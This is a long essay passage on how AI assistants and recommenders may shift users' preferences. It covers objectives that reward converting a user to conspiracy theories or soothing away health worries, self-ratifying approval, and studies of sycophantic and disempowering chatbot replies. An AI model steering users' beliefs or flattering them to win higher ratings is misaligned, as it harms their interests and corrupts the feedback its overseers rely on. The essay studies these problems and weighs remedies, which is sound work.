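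The last part lets one self score what happens to another. On a calm afternoon, Alice can give a low score to an evening when the assistant soothes her into eating badly, even though she would enjoy it at the time. Every step therefore has one score from each self, and the model doesn't determine which scores to add up, so the designer has to choose an objective that does.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the inaction policy always does nothing. Under the inaction policy, each possible sequence of the person's cognitive states, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, has some probability, and these probabilities together make up the natural preference evolution. A policy influences the person if it changes any of these probabilities. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

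Influence in this sense can be good, bad or accidental. Other researchers use a narrower idea, the instrumental control incentive. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a system has this incentive over something if choosing its effect on that thing, separately from all its other effects, would matter to its score. If an assistant gives Daniel good football news and he gambles more only as a side effect, it has influenced him but has no such incentive. The broader definition is better for judging an assistant, since Daniel loses the same money whether or not the assistant had the incentive.

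### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the simplest case that Carroll and colleagues work through, an assistant can show a man named Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and one step without exposure turns him back. Bob scores the two actions as follows. (The scores for doing nothing come from a second example that the paper describes as mathematically identical.)

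| | Conspiracy content | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the assistant has three steps and scores each one by Bob's preferences at that moment. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob doesn't want it yet, and the next two score +100 each, for a total of +100. Doing nothing scores 10 per step, or 30 in total, so the assistant converts him. With only two steps, converting him scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20, so the assistant leaves him alone. Compared with doing nothing, converting him scores 110 points lower at the first step and 90 points higher at each later one, so it has the higher total when there are three or more steps.

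The paper's main text also gives three steps, which the scores support, but its appendix is inconsistent. One table lists influence in Bob's case as advantageous at any horizon. Another lists it as advantageous from two steps, but gives three for an identical example.

If the assistant judges every step by Bob's initial preferences, three exposures score −300 and doing nothing scores +30, so it leaves him alone. This protects Bob only if he starts out sceptical. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant keeps showing him the content, and if he stopped believing it, the assistant would try to convert him back.

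Judging by his final preferences is worse. After three exposures, the final Bob is a conspiracy theorist who gives +100 to every exposure, including the one he objected to at the time. Conversion therefore scores 300, and it scores higher even with a single step, 100 to 10. The original Bob's objection never counts, which is a weakness of any test that relies only on later approval.

Judging by natural preferences means using the preferences Bob would have had at each step without the assistant. He would have remained a sceptic, so three exposures again score −300 and the assistant does nothing.

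In another example, Diana is lying tired on her sofa, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once it has energised her, she is glad of it and wants more. This example is mathematically identical to Bob's, so any objective that protects Bob from conversion also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. Many people would accept the nudge but reject the conversion, citing facts that the model leaves out, such as whether Diana signed up for a trainer. Designers could try to add these facts, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could include all the relevant ones.

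### Derek, the reluctant poet

An assistant that serves only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as Derek's case shows. The paper adapts this case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, and he does nothing about it. The assistant could motivate him, but once he lived as a poet he would dislike it and score each step at −10.

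While he is ambitious, Derek gives high scores to a life of poetry. An assistant that judges everything by his initial preferences therefore pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even after living it has made him want to leave. Judging by his natural preferences leads to the same result, because without the assistant he would have gone on longing to be a poet. With either objective, the assistant leaves Bob alone but makes Derek miserable.

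In another example from the paper's appendix, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant that serves his initial wish makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, as he had wanted, but he is now worried and disappointed. Carroll and colleagues admit that the case is somewhat implausible, but it is easy to imagine an assistant that helps someone reach a target by making them anxious about it.

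### Eight objectives and how they fail

The table shows what an assistant would do under each of the eight objectives for Bob, if he starts as a sceptic and has three steps left, and for Derek.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | It pays to turn people into selves who give higher scores |
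| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Earlier objections never count |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | It locks in old preferences and can make the later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the assistant | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | It can't aim beyond natural change, and can still cause harmful influence |
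| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are at each step, provided their preferences evolve naturally | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | It forbids good influence too |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Some influence pays immediately, and the assistant can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One chosen self throughout | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose, and serving that self may still change the person |
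| ParetoUD | Every possible self, none of whom may end up worse off than under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often only inaction qualifies |

Under final reward, the assistant stops pushing Derek at the last step, presumably because once he has left poetry, he longs for it again and approves of the earlier steps.

Real-time reward can favour something that no self wants. In one of the paper's examples, a person initially scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they score the same two options at 25 and 20, so both selves prefer being left alone. Over three steps, though, leaving the person alone totals 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second total is higher because the influenced self gives higher scores to both options, and adding the scores together assumes that a point means the same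 to both selves.

Constrained real-time reward is strict because cognitive states include beliefs. If the assistant tells Alice a true fact about her diet that she wouldn't otherwise have learned, her cognitive state evolves differently than it would have without the assistant, which the constraint rules out. An assistant that isn't allowed to inform people isn't much use, although a designer could loosen the constraint by treating beliefs separately from preferences.

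The usual training on ratings comes closest to final reward, but Carroll and colleagues think it would come close to real-time reward if users rated every reply as the conversation went on. In practice, training also mixes feedback from many people, which makes its objective harder to identify.

### Why planning less far ahead is not enough

The assistant leaves Bob alone when it plans only two steps ahead, so a designer might keep the planning horizon short. The paper supports part of this reasoning with a theorem about simple cases with two selves, where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher than any the assistant could achieve without changing them, real-time reward will always favour the change once the horizon is long enough.

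But a short horizon favours other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user distrust later recommendations, so a system that optimises only one step ahead chooses it, while a longer horizon usually discourages it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon could, however, reward the system for encouraging addictive use, which takes more time to increase engagement.

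It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but if it picks the one it predicts will lead to the longest session, it is already taking later steps into account. According to the paper's appendix, under mild assumptions, such a system will come to behave like one that plans ahead if developers keep retraining it on its own results.

### Requiring that no self be worse off

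The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows a policy, even one that influences the person, if every self they could become scores it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that it couldn't improve for any self without making it worse for another. The comparison with inaction comes from game theory, where a participant won't join a deal that leaves them worse off than staying out. The objective doesn't require comparing one self's scores with another's.

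The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. In either career, Taylor would prefer that career to the other and would think that staying stuck was the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

Bob and Derek have no such option. Each exposure leaves the sceptical Bob 110 points worse off than doing nothing would, so he vetoes all of them. Derek the poet vetoes encouragement to write poetry. An ordinary person has many possible selves, so a veto is more likely. Suppose each self has a 95% chance of accepting some useful action. If their opinions were independent, 20 selves would all accept it 36% of the time, and 100 selves less than 1% of the time. A person's selves agree more than that, so these figures are too low, but the rule still gets stricter as the assistant gains more ways to change someone, because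 each adds possible selves who can veto.

The rule also gives a veto to selves who will never exist, because it counts everyone the person could become under some policy, including a bad one. If the assistant could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that possible Bob can veto the assistant teaching the real Bob to check his sources. Excluding him would be sensible, but it would require judging which selves are legitimate, which the rule was meant to avoid.

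Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, designers should reconsider building the system at all. That is reasonable for a feed that shows people conspiracy videos, but less convincing for an assistant that someone already relies on, because withdrawing it would also harm some of that person's selves.

### What counts as doing nothing

Every use of natural preference evolution depends on the inaction policy. "Natural" is a misleading name for the result, which is only how Bob's preferences would change without this one system. His friends, advertisers and the makers of other software he uses may still be trying to change his mind.

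Suppose that, of every 100 people like Bob, 10 would come to believe a conspiracy theory with no chatbot, 20 with a rival chatbot and 15 with this assistant. The assistant has created five believers compared with no chatbot, but prevented five compared with the rival. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify content have the same difficulty choosing a baseline. Carroll and colleagues list baselines these researchers have used, including a feed in reverse chronological order, another recommender, random recommendations and no platform.

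The right baseline depends on the decision someone is making. If Alice is deciding whether to use an assistant, she should compare life with it to life without it. A developer deciding whether the assistant should remember past conversations should compare it with the same assistant without memory. If the assistant makes people more anxious about food compared with several reasonable baselines, the developer should worry more than if it does so compared with only one.

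For an assistant in daily use, "doing nothing" may have no clear meaning. If Alice asks whether a food is safe and gets no reply, the silence may alarm her. If the assistant has done her shopping for two years, doing nothing leaves her without groceries, which is very different from her never having used it. Even in their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to choose a default for the recommender, and they call their choice of ordinary news somewhat arbitrary. They argue that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is hard to define.

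The baseline's start date also matters. Suppose Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist, and the assistant judges its next few steps by his natural preferences. He would lose the belief after one step without exposure, so the assistant should show him the content once, while he still wants it, and then stop. But the paper's appendix reports that if the system replans at every step, restarting the baseline from Bob's current state, it shows him the content each time and he never recovers. An assistant that updates its record of a user every night could make the same mistake by treating the effects of its past influence as the user's natural starting point.

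Natural change can also be bad. Without help, Daniel may gamble more each year, and a lonely person may withdraw further. An assistant that left them on that course would have no influence, but it wouldn't do them any good. A large measured influence is therefore a reason to find out how it happened and whether the person wanted it.

### Estimating what would have happened

Nobody can observe the same person with and without an assistant over the same period. A developer can give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of a large group and compare the two halves, but this shows only average effects. If the assistant makes 10 people in 100 more anxious about food and 10 less anxious, the average may not change.

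*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper led by Micah Carroll, tried to predict a recommender's influence before it was deployed. The researchers trained a model to infer users' preferences from their past choices and to predict how those preferences would change under a new recommender. They compared the predicted changes with what they called safe shifts, which they based on users' initial preferences and the preferences users would have had if the system had recommended items at random. They then trained recommenders with a penalty for causing changes that departed from the safe shifts.

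In simulation, the penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than the others. The researchers' estimates correlated strongly with the true values, which they knew because they had built the simulated users. With real people, they could check only whether the model predicted behaviour. They also had to assume how preferences lead to choices, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Random recommendations are a questionable baseline, since hardly anyone would see a random feed if the recommender didn't exist.

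*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) proposes removing the incentive to influence users instead of measuring the effect. It defines a "delicate state" as something a system should have no reason to control, such as a user's preferences. A causal model then separates the routes by which an action affects the system's score. An article can raise the score by suiting the interests Bob already has, or by changing his beliefs so that later articles satisfy him more. The system gets credit only for the first route. Its score is calculated as if Bob's beliefs were what they would naturally have been, so it gains nothing from changing them.

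The method doesn't prevent accidental influence. It is safest when side effects on the delicate state are mostly harmless. Carroll and colleagues note that Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender didn't meet this condition. Derek's case adds another problem, because judging by natural preferences led the assistant to push him into poetry.

Kanwal and Tran's July 2026 paper is the most direct successor to this work. They take the no-self-worse-off rule as evidence that caution alone makes alignment trivial, and argue that designers need to model how people's evaluations change and decide which changes count as good. "Trivial" is too strong, since the rule allows the assistant to help Taylor. But they are right that the rule can't distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Designers need a standard for acceptable ways of changing someone to do that, for instance that the person agreed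 to the change beforehand, knew it was happening and could stop it. Diana's trainer could meet that standard, but an assistant that quietly fed Bob conspiracy theories couldn't.

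## Asking the person afterwards

A simpler way to judge an influence would be to ask the person later whether they are glad of it. Diana would say she was glad of her trainer. But once Bob believed the conspiracy theories, he would say the same about the assistant that fed them to him.

Retrospective endorsement, a person's approval of something after it has happened, still has an appeal as a target of assistance because the person then knows how things went. When Alice chooses her dinner at three in the afternoon, she has to guess how hungry she will be and how much she will enjoy a burger. By the next morning she knows how much she enjoyed it, and hunger and the smell of food no longer influence her judgment. That judgment is also her own, so the assistant doesn't need a theory of what is good for her.

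Hindsight has flaws even if nobody tampers with it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) found that people rated the same decision as better made when it turned out well. If an assistant talks Daniel into a £200 bet and he wins, he will probably be glad, even though the advice was bad. Kanwal and Tran also review research showing that after choosing between options, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. An assistant's suggestion is likely to matter most in those decisions. Someone torn between two flats may take the one the assistant recommends and be pleased with it a month later, but might have been just as pleased with the other.

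### "As judged by themselves"

The best-known standard for steering people's choices comes from *Nudge* (2008), in which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". One way to read this is that people should approve of the nudge afterwards. Suppose a cafeteria puts the fruit before the cake, so that customers take more fruit. On this reading, the cafeteria meets the standard if those customers later think they are better off, whatever the manager thinks.

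Robert Sugden objects that Thaler and Sunstein don't really rely on the customers' judgement. They say that people choose badly when they would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This makes the judge an inner rational agent, which Sugden doubts anyone has. A real customer may know perfectly well that cake is fattening, take it because it is in front of her, and see no mistake in that. Correcting her reasoning wouldn't settle what she would choose either, because wanting cake more when it is at eye level isn't a reasoning error. So the manager ends up deciding what the customer would want and treating that as the customer's own judgement.

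Asking actual customers afterwards would meet this objection, but Sunstein himself identified a further problem in a 2018 comment on how to evaluate nudges. Sometimes the nudge creates the preference by which people later judge it. Customers may be content with whichever food they ended up with, fruit or cake. Both arrangements then satisfy the standard, so the manager can't use it to choose between them.

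### When a change approves of itself

Alice's case is worse because, as Carroll and colleagues describe her, she endorses the assistant's influence as well as her dinner. Since the assistant soothed away her worries about her health, she has stopped minding that she eats badly. If asked, she says that she enjoyed the burger and that the assistant was right to calm her down, because the worry was unpleasant and she no longer sees the point of it. This is a self-ratifying change, meaning a change of preferences that makes the person approve of that same change. Alice would have objected out of concern for her health, but the assistant had removed that concern.

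A change that leads a person to approve of it afterwards can be a good one. People who learn to read are glad they did, and many former gamblers are glad they recovered. But people also come to approve of bad changes, so their approval doesn't show whether a change was good.

People can also lose the ability to notice what they have lost. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. A doctor whose judgement has weakened is less able to notice the change, so she might sincerely recommend the tool.

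### Harman on being glad later

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman explains why a person's later approval, even if reasonable, may not justify what led to it. Her paper *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) starts with a case where predicting later feelings is a good way to decide. She is choosing between working on a paper and seeing a film. She realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked and sorry if she went out, so she concludes that she should work.

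She then considers the parents of a deaf baby who could give him hearing through medical treatment. Suppose they decline. Their son grows up deaf, and they love him as he is, with the character and friendships that his life has given him. They wouldn't exchange him for the rather different person who would have grown up hearing, so they are glad they declined. They can predict all this while he is still a baby. If Harman's reasoning about the paper were always valid, they could conclude that they should decline the treatment. She thinks this would be a bad argument. (She takes it that being able to hear would be better for him, which many deaf people dispute, but the argument works for any choice that is worse for a child and that loving parents would later be glad of.)

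Harman argues that the parents' later gladness is reasonable, because loving someone makes it reasonable to prefer that he be the person he is, even if a different life would have been better for him. But she rejects the principle that if people know they will reasonably prefer something later, they should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is much more plausible. If Alice knows that she will have good evidence tomorrow that a restaurant has closed, she may as well believe it today. The parents' later preference, however, will come from an attachment they don't yet have, to a person their choice will help to shape, and not from new evidence that bears on the treatment.

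On this account, the importance of a person's gladness depends on where it comes from. Harman will be glad that she worked because the paper already mattered to her the night before, so her gladness is evidence about an aim she had when she chose. Alice's contentment isn't evidence of that kind, because she has only stopped caring whether the burgers are harmless, without finding out that they were.

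### When every choice endorses itself

The parents would probably also be glad if they went ahead with the treatment. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) discusses choices like this, in which what a person prefers depends on what they choose. His main example is someone who would prefer to be single if they married and to be married if they stayed single, and so would prefer the alternative either way. In the opposite case, the person would prefer whichever option they chose. Suppose this is true of Alice, who can take a job at a law firm or a place at a music school. Since she would approve of either choice afterwards, her approval can't help her decide.

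Bykvist argues that how someone would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what is best for them. Roughly, he would compare how much Alice the lawyer would favour being a lawyer with how much Alice the musician would favour being a musician. That is a sensible way to choose a career, if we could measure how strongly each Alice favours her life, but it doesn't protect against self-ratifying influence. If the soothed Alice would rate her life at 9, and the Alice who keeps struggling with her diet would rate hers at 6, the comparison favours soothing her.

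### The same fault in a formal model

A more exact definition doesn't remove the fault. Kanwal and Tran include later approval among the conditions that an AI system should meet. They call it reflective endorsement, although it requires no informed or unhurried thought, only approval from the person's final preferences. They write τ (tau) for everything that happens between Alice and the assistant, including how her beliefs and preferences change, and θ_T for her preferences at the final step, T. A measure D is high if, looking back, she would prefer some readily available change to what happened. A system meets the condition if

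D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε (epsilon) is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designer will tolerate.

If the assistant soothes Alice until she is content, D is zero. If it encourages her to eat well and she is still annoyed at step T about a month of bland dinners, D is above zero. An assistant that manipulated her can therefore meet the condition, while one that did what she originally asked can fail it. The final-reward objective has the same weakness.

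Kanwal and Tran also use another condition, bounded influence, which compares Alice's expected preferences with what they would be under a baseline, such as having no assistant. It limits both the gap at any step and the total of the gaps over time. Suppose Alice's concern for her health is 8 out of 10 and would stay there without the assistant, but the assistant's soothing lowers it by 1 each month. After six months the gap is 6, and the six monthly gaps add up to 21. If the designer had capped the gap at 3, the assistant would break the limit in the fourth month, however content Alice was.

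The paper describes the step-by-step limit as a limit on how quickly preferences change. As written, though, it limits how far Alice's preferences can be from the baseline at each moment, so a slow change would eventually exceed it too. This limit suits Alice's case but would be too strict for someone who has used a language tutor for ten years.

Epistemic integrity is the condition that a system should not, in expectation, increase a person's factual errors about things that shape their preferences. It would rule out telling Alice that fast food is harmless, but not calming her with true statements, such as frequent reminders that one meal makes little difference. Only the limit on influence guards against that kind of soothing, and it depends on choosing a good baseline.

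Kanwal and Tran also point out that whether a person approves afterwards depends on when they are asked. Alice might be content after six months and appalled after ten years, when she has heart disease. They suggest that a designer could require approval over a period instead of at one moment. This would help if the consequences eventually reach her, but not if she stays content throughout.

### How people rate harmful conversations

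*Who's in Charge?* gives some evidence about ratings before and after people act on what an AI tells them. The researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a language model to identify conversations that might disempower the user. In some, the AI confirmed doubtful beliefs. In others, the user left moral judgements to the AI, or personal decisions such as what to write to a partner.

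For all three kinds of harm, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations in general. Among conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, the share was well below average when users had handed over moral judgements or decisions, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

A separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 includes examples of both outcomes. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of actions like this in 0.018% of the conversations, or about 270. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048%, or about 720. Some of these users had come to believe that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and some ended relationships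 because of such beliefs, but most expressed no regret.

The study gives only weak evidence that people recognise bad advice once they have acted on it, because it compared different conversations and didn't ask the same users twice. The researchers also identified harmful actions partly by looking for regret, so low ratings in that group are no surprise. The high ratings for conversations where users adopted false beliefs have the same problem, because the signs of adopting one included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Anthropic adds in its summary of the research that people who leave ratings may not be typical users and are more likely to rate conversations that stand out.

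Even so, the false beliefs fit the pattern of self-ratifying change, because someone convinced that the police are watching him will think well of the assistant that confirmed it. The study can't show that Claude caused these beliefs, since users often brought them to the conversation and looked for agreement.

The researchers also tested whether training would discourage such replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, then scored them with a preference model (also called a reward model). Although this model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, the ones it scored highest were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. It neither favoured disempowering replies, as users apparently did, nor penalised them.

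### Flattery and the verdict on it

A randomised experiment can show whether the assistant's behaviour caused both the harm and the approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Across 11 leading AI models, it found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. It also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

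The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

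In the other experiment, 804 people read about an invented dispute and one AI reply to it. The flattering reply had larger effects on their judgement. Its readers rated the person in the story 62% more in the right and 28% less willing to make amends, and they again rated the reply itself 9% higher.

Participants were assigned at random, so the flattery caused both the higher ratings and the stronger belief in being right. The two probably support each other, since a woman who has become surer that her sister was to blame has more reason to think the advice was good. The sycophantic model's replies also mentioned the other person less often, so she heard less that might have changed her mind. But participants rated the replies straight after the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether she would still approve a month later if her sister had stopped calling.

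### Repairing the test

Requiring the earlier self's approval as well as the later one's would have protected Alice, because at the start she would have said that she didn't want to stop caring about her health. This rule is looser than giving a veto to every self she could become, since it counts only two actual selves. But it blocks some good changes, because people often can't see the value of something until they have it. The result also depends on which earlier self the assistant asks. If it asks for Alice's approval every week, she may agree each time to worry slightly less the next week, and by week 50 reach a point she would have refused in week 1. If her wishes in week 1 always decide the matter, she is stuck with them.

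A better question to ask the earlier Alice is how the assistant may change her mind. She might accept any change that comes from learning true facts or trying new food, but refuse any that comes from the assistant making her feel better about a problem she still has. Her answer can stay useful for years because it doesn't specify what she must end up wanting.

Another remedy is to ask for approval again after telling the person how the change came about. Someone could tell Alice that the assistant had reassured her about her diet 200 times that year, and that its developers had trained it to maximise her satisfaction. If she is angry, her earlier approval depended on not knowing this. If she isn't, her approval is harder to interpret. She may have good reasons, or she may now care so little about her health that the reassurance doesn't bother her. The parents in Harman's example know exactly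 how they came to be glad, and their gladness still doesn't show that they chose well. The assistant shouldn't write this account itself, because it could easily describe the soothing as kindness, so a dated list of what it said would be better.

Approval is also more reliable if the assistant can't affect it. After Alice has spent a few weeks without the assistant, someone else could ask whether she approves of the change. If she is worried about her diet again, her contentment depended on constant reassurance. If she is still content, the change has lasted, but it may not have been good for her. A break also has drawbacks for people who rely on the assistant every day.

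Keeping Alice's later answer out of training also matters, because an assistant whose score doesn't depend on her approval gains nothing by influencing it. The incentive to influence approval can return if the developer keeps whichever version of the assistant gets the most favorable answers, or trains it on simulations of what people would say in hindsight.

The last fix is to treat regret as stronger evidence than contentment. Suppose an assistant's influence helps 100 people and harms another 100. Of those it helped, 90 are glad and 10 regret it. Of those it harmed, 70 are glad, because the influence also changed how they judge it, and 30 regret it. Among the 160 who are glad, 56% were helped, hardly more than the 50% expected without asking. Among the 40 who regret it, 75% were harmed. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever influence makes people approve of it, because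 anyone who regrets it does so despite that pressure.

Regret can mislead as well. A companion app that tells a departing user that it will be lonely without her may make her regret leaving. Someone who has just quit smoking may regret it every afternoon for a month. *Who's in Charge?* also notes that people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to say so, and that others may not realise for years that anything went wrong. Developers should therefore investigate even a few complaints and shouldn't take silence as approval.

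Most requests don't need these repairs. An assistant that books a hotel has little chance to change what its user wants from a hotel, so it can just ask whether she liked it. In Alice's case, someone other than the assistant should ask whether she has stopped caring about anything that used to matter to her, and whether she knows why.

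## How much say a person's future selves should have

Someone can ask Alice next month whether she is still glad that she stopped worrying about her diet, but nobody can ask the Alice of ten years from now about a choice she is making today. Suppose she wants to spend a year travelling and asks her assistant to arrange a £20,000 loan, which she will repay at £360 a month for ten years, about £43,000 in all. She has read the terms, she is calm, and she says that her later self can look after herself. The assistant didn't suggest the idea, and she has never told it to keep her out of debt. The main argument against the loan is the harm to the woman who will repay it, and some philosophers think it isn't obvious that she and the borrower are the same person.

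### What makes Alice the same person

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, defends what he calls reductionism, the view that a person's existence over time consists in a brain and body continuing to exist and a series of linked physical and mental events, with no soul or other deep fact behind them. He compares people to nations. France exists, but its existence involves nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory.

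Two psychological relations matter in this account. Connectedness means having direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still having an old belief, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Suppose, as an invented example, that Alice keeps 95% of her links from each year to the next and never regains the others. She will have about 60% of them after ten years and 13% after forty. Because the chain is unbroken, she will still be continuous with the woman who took out the loan, but only weakly connected to her.

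Parfit then argues that identity isn't what matters in survival. He imagines surgeons transplanting the two halves of his brain into two bodies, and both people waking up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, because they are two people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. Yet his relation to each contains everything worth having in ordinary survival. He concludes that what matters is connectedness and continuity, which usually accompany identity but can exist without it.

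### Caring less, and harming someone

Parfit argues that if connectedness is one of a person's reasons for caring about her future, it can't be irrational for her to care less about a time when there will be less of it. So if he faces a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years, he can rationally care less about the later one. A critic might object that every part of his future is equally his, which Parfit thinks is true but trivial. His children and his most distant cousins are all equally his relatives, but the cousins couldn't demand equal shares in his will.

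This argument doesn't justify eating the burger. Parfit points out that a person is hardly more connected to herself tomorrow than to herself next month, so Alice has no such reason to disregard the next day's stomach ache. Strotz's result also implies that if connectedness fell at a steady rate, as in the invented figures, caring less as it fell wouldn't make her reverse her plans. The argument applies to longer-term decisions, such as those about smoking, pensions and long loans.

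The same premise also supports protecting the later self. Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking, knowing and hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly in fifty years. The boy regards that older man much as he regards his friends' aged parents. If the older man is like another person, harming him is like harming another person, and the older man can't defend himself. Future selves, like future generations, "have no vote". Parfit concludes that great imprudence is morally wrong, even when it isn't irrational. This strengthens the case for paternalism, because people generally think it is acceptable to stop serious wrongdoing but not mere foolishness.

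So Alice might be rational to care less about her later self and still be morally wrong to act on it. An assistant that considered only whether she was rational would find no mistake in her request and arrange the loan, but one that also considered whether she was doing wrong would hesitate, as it would if she asked to borrow money in her sister's name.

If future selves counted exactly as other people do, very little of the freedom Mill defended would remain, since almost every choice affects some later self. Parfit doesn't go that far. He denies that autonomy includes a right to do oneself great harm for no good reason, but he accepts that people learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders find it hard to know what is a mistake. Alice can probably manage the repayments, she has a good reason to borrow, and her later self will have the memories of the trip. The assistant should therefore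 tell her the total cost and then arrange the loan. If she would probably lose her home because of the loan, Parfit's argument would give the assistant a much stronger reason to refuse.

### Equal concern for a whole life

The older view, called temporal neutrality, is that a person should care equally about all parts of her life. Henry Sidgwick wrote that "my feelings a year hence should be just as important to me" as those of the next minute, provided he could predict them equally well. John Rawls disagreed with Sidgwick about much else but agreed with him on this, as Samuel Scheffler notes in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*.

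Thomas Nagel argues that reasons don't belong to particular moments. If Alice will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks, she has a reason to start learning it now, whether or not she feels like it. David Brink appeals to compensation. If Alice saves money this year, she gets the benefit later herself, whereas a stranger's benefit wouldn't make up for her loss. He thinks this explains why she should be neutral between times in her own life without having to be neutral between herself and everyone else. Parfit could reply that the compensation is weaker if the later Alice is only weakly connected to the Alice who saved.

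Meghan Sullivan rejects this kind of reply. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2014), she says that persistence doesn't come in degrees and that rational planning follows identity. In her later book, *Time Biases* (2018), she argues that an event's distance in time gives nobody a reason to care about it more or less. She argues that psychological change doesn't give such a reason either, using the example of Jonathan, a stressed and outgoing lawyer who becomes quiet and peaceful on a meditation retreat. She thinks that before the retreat, he has just as much reason to care about himself during it as at any other time.

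Campbell (2019), reviewing the book, doubts that the example refutes Parfit. Jonathan may always have had a quiet side that the retreat brings out, in which case he is still strongly connected to the person he becomes. If the retreat removed all his present goals and intentions, it would be less clear that he must care as much about that person. That seems right, and it suggests that the two sides differ little over Alice's loan. Most people share many goals, habits and memories with themselves ten years earlier, so the disagreement becomes serious only over longer periods or after drastic changes.

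Neutrality, or equal concern for every part of a person's life, is harder to defend when her ideals will change. Brink's *Prudence and Authenticity* (2003) considers young radicals who can predict that middle age and parenthood will make them want comfort and security. Neutrality seems to require them to give up some of what they now believe in for the sake of what they will later want. An assistant that urged a 20-year-old activist to take a safe job would be promoting the values of someone she hopes not to become. Neutrality is more convincing about things she will need whatever she comes to value, such as her health and enough money to live on.

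If Alice asked about the loan, a neutral assistant would tell her that she will repay more than twice what she borrows, and ask whether the trip is worth that over the whole ten years. Neutrality is a standard for her own choice, so it doesn't entitle the assistant to choose for her. Tyler Cowen suggests in Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler’s stance on time neutrality* (2025) that neutrality may apply to judgements about social welfare without applying to each individual's decisions, though he also thinks that almost everyone should be somewhat more neutral than they are. On that view, a developer could give later hardship full weight when deciding whether its assistant should advertise loans, and still let Alice take one.

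### Selves that don't bind one another

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden denies that a person has any special rational duty to agree with herself at other times. He starts with a physicist called Fickle Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics during the day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while physicists at a conference who disagree in the same way seem reasonable. Hedden thinks this is because the conference physicists have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. In his view, two people with the same evidence should agree just as much as Frank should agree with himself.

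He defends two claims. The first is that what someone ought to think at a given time depends directly only on her state of mind at that time, so her past attitudes matter only through the traces they have left, such as memories. The second is that her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. One of his arguments uses a teleporter that destroys a traveller and creates two exact copies of her. Philosophers dispute whether either copy is the traveller, but we can work out what each copy should believe without settling this, because each should believe what her own evidence supports.

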